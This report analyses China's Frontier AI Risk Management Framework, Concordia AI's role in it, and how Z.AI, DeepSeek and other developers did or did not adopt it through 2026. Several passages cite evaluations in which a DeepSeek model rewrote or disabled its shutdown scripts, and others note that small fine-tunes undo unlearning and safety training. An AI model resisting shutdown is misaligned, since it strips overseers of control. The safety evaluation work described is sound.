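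Concordia promoted version 2.0 less prominently than the first version, at least in its headlines. Between July and October 2026, its newsletter ran headlines about the State of AI Safety report, the forum and the platform, but none about version 2.0. A September headline announcing "China's new AI safety framework" referred to the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a separate document by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. A reference to "China's AI safety framework" could therefore mean either document.

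### Author, evaluator and reporter

Concordia helped write the framework, and Tse told the podcast that Concordia also sits on national standards committees and advises government bodies. It is one of the main English-language sources on the progress of AI safety in China, and foreigners rely on it heavily. The podcast's host, who said he had never been to China, told listeners that Tse's evidence suggested the situation was very different from what many in the West assume.

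Concordia discloses its part in the framework. The July 2025 newsletter names it as co-author in both the account of Zhou's speech and the list of publications, and Tse mentioned the co-authorship in the interview. Time identified Tse as Concordia's founder and chief executive, though his links for two claims went to Concordia's own report.

Disclosure does not remove the problem, as a small example from the newsletter shows. Concordia wrote that the practical effect of China's global action plan on AI was uncertain and that the significance of a ministerial meeting was unclear. It added no similar caution about the framework, even though the obvious question was whether any developer would use it. Concordia could have said that there was little to report yet because the framework was only days old.

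Concordia AI accepted money from DeepSeek for its November 2026 assessment and disclosed the terms. The assessment compared DeepSeek's model with three rivals, including one from Z.AI, which was publishing the open-weight companion with Concordia that same month. The assessment's web page does not mention this partnership. Still, the results do not seem slanted towards either company. With guardrails, DeepSeek's model did as well as or better than comparable open-weight models, but it remained clearly worse than the others at avoiding persuasion on harmful topics.

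The best reason to trust Concordia is its willingness to publish bad news. It announced that risk indices had risen severalfold, which an organisation that only wanted to make China look good would not have done. Concordia is more enthusiastic when describing its own projects, and so is the laboratory. A Tsinghua University page about the Shanghai AI Lab technical report includes the claim that "international AI safety institutions" had adopted the report, but names none of them.

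Outside analysts have mostly been harsher because they look at companies' conduct. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy, and that DeepSeek released its V3.2 model without documented safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 (3.6%), and nine had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

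That percentage is somewhat unfair to the companies, because the count goes back to 2021, when hardly anyone published such tests, and companies may have tested models privately. Even so, there is a wide gap between the companies' disclosures and the government activity that Tse described in Time. Both accounts can be accurate, because Chinese officials and academics were paying much more attention to AI safety while the companies building the models said very little about it publicly.

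## Whether Chinese developers adopted it, August 2025 to December 2026

Adoption here means that a developer publicly binds its own models to the framework or to an equivalent of its own. This goes further than citing the framework, helping to write it, or acting as it recommends without giving it as the reason. No leading Chinese developer appears to have adopted it in this sense before December 2026, when DeepSeek published a policy that refers to the framework's red lines. The evidence for every other company is weaker.

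### The starting point in 2025

AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had not yet met the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, although compliance was patchy in other countries too. None of the twelve companies that METR counted in December 2025 as having published frontier safety policies came from mainland China.

AI Frontiers also reported that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of the Chinese industry commitments in July 2025. CAICT apparently still counted DeepSeek's first-round signature in its total of 22 signatories, but the company did not seem an obvious candidate to publish a safety policy.

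The framework's influence in 2025 is easier to see in testing than in company policy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observed that Shanghai AI Laboratory's findings showed Chinese risk evaluations becoming more like British and American ones in the risks they covered and in their methods. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software from the UK's AI Security Institute.

The Tsinghua University page claims that unnamed international institutions had adopted the technical report, but the only exchange on record is the laboratory's own use of a British institute's software. The claim could still be true in the sense that a safety institute reused some of the tests. That wouldn't be adoption by a developer, because safety institutes have no frontier models of their own for the framework to cover.

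Chinese developers disclosed more in early 2026 but published no policies. Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax prepared to go public, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* welcomed their listing documents as a new way to see how large developers talk about safety. Such documents describe business risks for investors, which is very different from promising to hold back a dangerous model. In early February, thirteen Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Neither development has any known link to the framework.

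### The staged release of GLM-5.3

The first clear case of a Chinese developer acting in line with the framework came on 14 August 2026, when Z.AI announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.AI said it would therefore delay releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It gave the model first to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own servers, and released the weights last.

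A month earlier, Z.AI's founder Tang Jie had argued that security comes from openness, not barriers, according to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026). The delay does not quite contradict this, because Z.AI did release the weights. But the company had accepted that a specific dangerous skill could justify holding a model back for a while.

It is less clear how much a two-week delay improves safety. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary guardrails with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. A short delay gives defenders a head start on finding and fixing flaws in their own software, and gives the developer time to train the model to refuse more requests. But the model keeps its ability to hack, and once the weights are released, anyone with some skill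 can undo the refusal training.

Under version 2.0 of the framework, which had been out for about a month by then, models in the yellow zone should get a controlled release. Z.AI is not known to have mentioned the framework in August or to have put GLM-5.3 in a zone. The new model was unusually good at breaking into computers, which gave Z.AI an obvious reason for caution regardless of the framework.

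### The open-weight companion

The open-weight companion to version 2.0, published in November 2026, explicitly connects the framework to a Chinese developer, Z.AI. Five people from Concordia and three from Z.AI wrote it after workshops on open-weight models in Paris and at the World AI Conference. It uses GLM-5.3 as an example of how a developer can choose between release channels instead of only deciding whether to release.

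The companion's thresholds are lower partly because of what a developer has to assess. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can test the system as it runs, with filters and monitoring in place. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues want developers to assess what a well-resourced attacker could make the model do by training it further.

They describe a range of possible users, from ordinary people who use published tricks to get around safeguards to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. How these users interact matters most, because a professional team only has to strip out a model's safeguards once and upload the result for people with no special skills to download it. The developer cannot give researchers access without also giving it to criminals, because everyone gets access at the same moment.

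The companion also adds societal resilience to the E-T-C analysis, meaning a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, for example through better cyber defences or compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A model crosses a threshold when its environment, the threat source and its capabilities together create more risk than society can absorb. Open weights can increase both risk and resilience, because defenders can use them as well as attackers.

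This is reasonable in principle but hard to apply. The same model could be acceptable in a country with strong defences and unacceptable in one without, but a developer releases the weights to every country at once. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" but do not say whose resilience should count.

The zones then translate into decisions about release:

| Zone | Condition | Release |
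|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously modified versions | Full release of the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Staged release, access for vetted users, or access through the developer's servers while it evaluates releasing the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone release until re-evaluation |

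The green zone is demanding because it also covers modified versions of a model. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, since nobody can reactivate a skill the model never learned. A user can still supply the missing information later. A developer that took this seriously would rarely put a model with strong biological or hacking skills in the green zone.

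The companion leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This omission is strange because Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, published the same month, found that guardrails made the model much less likely to rewrite its shutdown scripts, and those guardrails do not come with the downloaded weights. Despite the doubts about those figures, they are some evidence that openness affects the risk of loss of control too.

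The companion makes recommendations and invitations but does not commit Z.AI to follow them. The company does not promise to sort its next model into a zone or to withhold one that lands in the red. Z.AI has therefore contributed to the framework's extension to open weights without adopting it. The companion also does not fulfil Zhipu's Seoul promise. The company has already helped to write most of the text it would need for a policy on its own models, so publishing one would be a small step.

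### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek, which had never signed the Seoul commitments, was the first to take that step. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing systemic risks. The policy lists the risks that concern DeepSeek, explains how the company will test for them and sets conditions for release, so it is a frontier safety framework in the usual sense.

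DeepSeek assesses each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These closely match the areas in which version 2.0 of the framework has red lines (a footnote in the companion includes chemical risks among them). The policy also refers to the red-line categories of version 2.0, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). In each area, the model goes into one of three tiers:

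- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model available. DeepSeek can release their weights under its standard procedures.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse them against the red lines, reduce the risks, consider a phased rollout and get approval from its ethics committee.
- L3 models match or beat the leading closed models. The committee must approve these too, and DeepSeek can release the weights only if its analysis documents a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines.

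DeepSeek's approval of a model for use on its own servers does not automatically cover releasing it for download. Before any open release, the company will test the model in all four areas without the guardrails that protect its online service. Future model cards, the documents that accompany a release, will state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to release the model.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The people who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. This is a useful protection, though everyone involved normally works for DeepSeek.

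Concordia's work seems fairly likely to have influenced the policy. DeepSeek had just paid Concordia to test its model, and according to ChinaTechNews, the policy's central question is which release channel and conditions suit each model. Tse and colleagues had put the question almost the same way in November, and had also recommended comparing open models with closed ones and scaling the precautions accordingly. DeepSeek may also have had other reasons to act. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had already reported in October that DeepSeek's model could disable shutdown software.

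DeepSeek's tiers nevertheless work differently from the framework's zones. A yellow line depends on a threat scenario, whereas the boundary of L1 moves up whenever anyone releases a stronger open model. If a rival published the weights of a dangerous model, a DeepSeek model that was almost as dangerous would count as L1 and would not need the red-line analysis.

This is partly reasonable, because a model adds little risk if attackers can already download a better one. But every developer could reason the same way, and the companion itself warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up. The test could also be very lenient. For example, V4 Pro 0813 would probably be L1 throughout, despite the shutdown results, given how it compared with other open-weight models in Concordia AI's tests.

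The policy sets no fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for its strongest models, so outsiders will mostly have to trust the model card. Liu doubts whether companies will enforce commitments they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. This doubt applies equally to Western developers' policies, and it is too early to judge DeepSeek by its conduct. Even so, the policy counts as adopting an equivalent, because DeepSeek has stated publicly what it must do before it releases a model.

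### Other developers

In October 2026, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot AI was curbing cyber offense in its Kimi models and that ByteDance had a new safety department. Both are signs that companies were taking safety more seriously. Moonshot's measures are more relevant to the framework because they address one of its risk areas and Kimi K3 is a strong open-weight model. But there is no known evidence that the framework influenced either company's decision, and ByteDance could have a safety department without having a rule about when to stop a release.

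Alibaba went further in one respect by launching Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights, unlike its earlier flagship models (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). It also announced safeguards against dangerous uses, according to Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). Keeping the weights private makes the yellow zone's controls possible, so the result is in line with the framework.

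However, Alibaba may have kept the model closed for reasons that had little to do with safety, so a closed model is poor evidence of a safety policy. Alibaba charges for access to the model and earns less if people can run it themselves. Chinese developers also had to consider export rules. Trivium China discussed reported talks between the commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu that could change how companies release weights.

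Alibaba, Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax had no known frontier safety framework of their own by 5 December 2026. MiniMax, like Z.AI, had therefore not yet kept its Seoul promise.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has the least excuse for not adopting the framework, because it wrote the document and releases its own models. It left its Intern models out of both published rounds of tests and is not known to have placed any of them in one of the framework's zones since.

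### The government-backed framework

Voluntary adoption would matter less if the government built the framework's ideas into national standards. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the obvious place to look for them. Version 2.0 came out in September 2025, two months after the first version of the Shanghai framework, and version 3.0 followed in September 2026.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) shows little sign of borrowing directly from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Its preface describes it as building on the committee's own versions 1.0 and 2.0, with help from unnamed research institutes and companies. It also keeps its own structure, dividing risks into those inherent in AI, those that arise from AI's application and those that follow indirectly, and then listing technical and governance measures. The table of contents includes principles for grading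 risks, but no yellow or red lines.

The two documents raise some of the same concerns. The preface to version 3.0 warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and could develop faster than people can predict or control. Many people were worried about that by 2026, so the similarity does not establish a link.

The laboratory is linked to TC260 through Zhou Bowen, who was made chair of TC260's new working group on AI safety in March 2026, according to Concordia AI. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for it to anticipate frontier risks. TC260's priorities for the year were more practical, such as agent safety, guardrails and data protection, but Zhou is now well placed to bring the laboratory's ideas into national standards. So far the documented borrowing has been from TC260, which the open-weight companion cites on the duties of open-source developers.

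### Convergence and its critics

The optimistic reading is that China is gradually converging with international practice, with Z.AI's delay and DeepSeek's policy as the main evidence from companies.

In February 2026 CAICT, a state institution, expanded its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. However, it publishes results without naming the models, and it had not said when it would test all the new risks. Two influential groups of Chinese legal scholars called for any future AI law to address extreme risks. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, Beijing may also introduce "tiered governance" of open-weight models, which would presumably put stricter conditions on more dangerous ones.

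Critics look at the models that anyone can already download. Lawfare reported that a joint American and British evaluation found Kimi K3 roughly equal to the American frontier of about six months earlier. The article suggests that neither government would be happy once everyone had access to powerful AI hacking tools, which could be only months away. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats advanced Chinese AI as a threat to American national security. Beijing evidently saw the risk differently, since Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not find the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable.

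The critics have the better case on the present level of risk, though the optimists are right about the direction. A policy published in December 2026 cannot recall weights that people downloaded in August. DeepSeek's strictest conditions also apply only to models that match the leading closed ones. A model that trails the American frontier by six months would be L2 at most, or L1 if another Chinese developer had already released something stronger.
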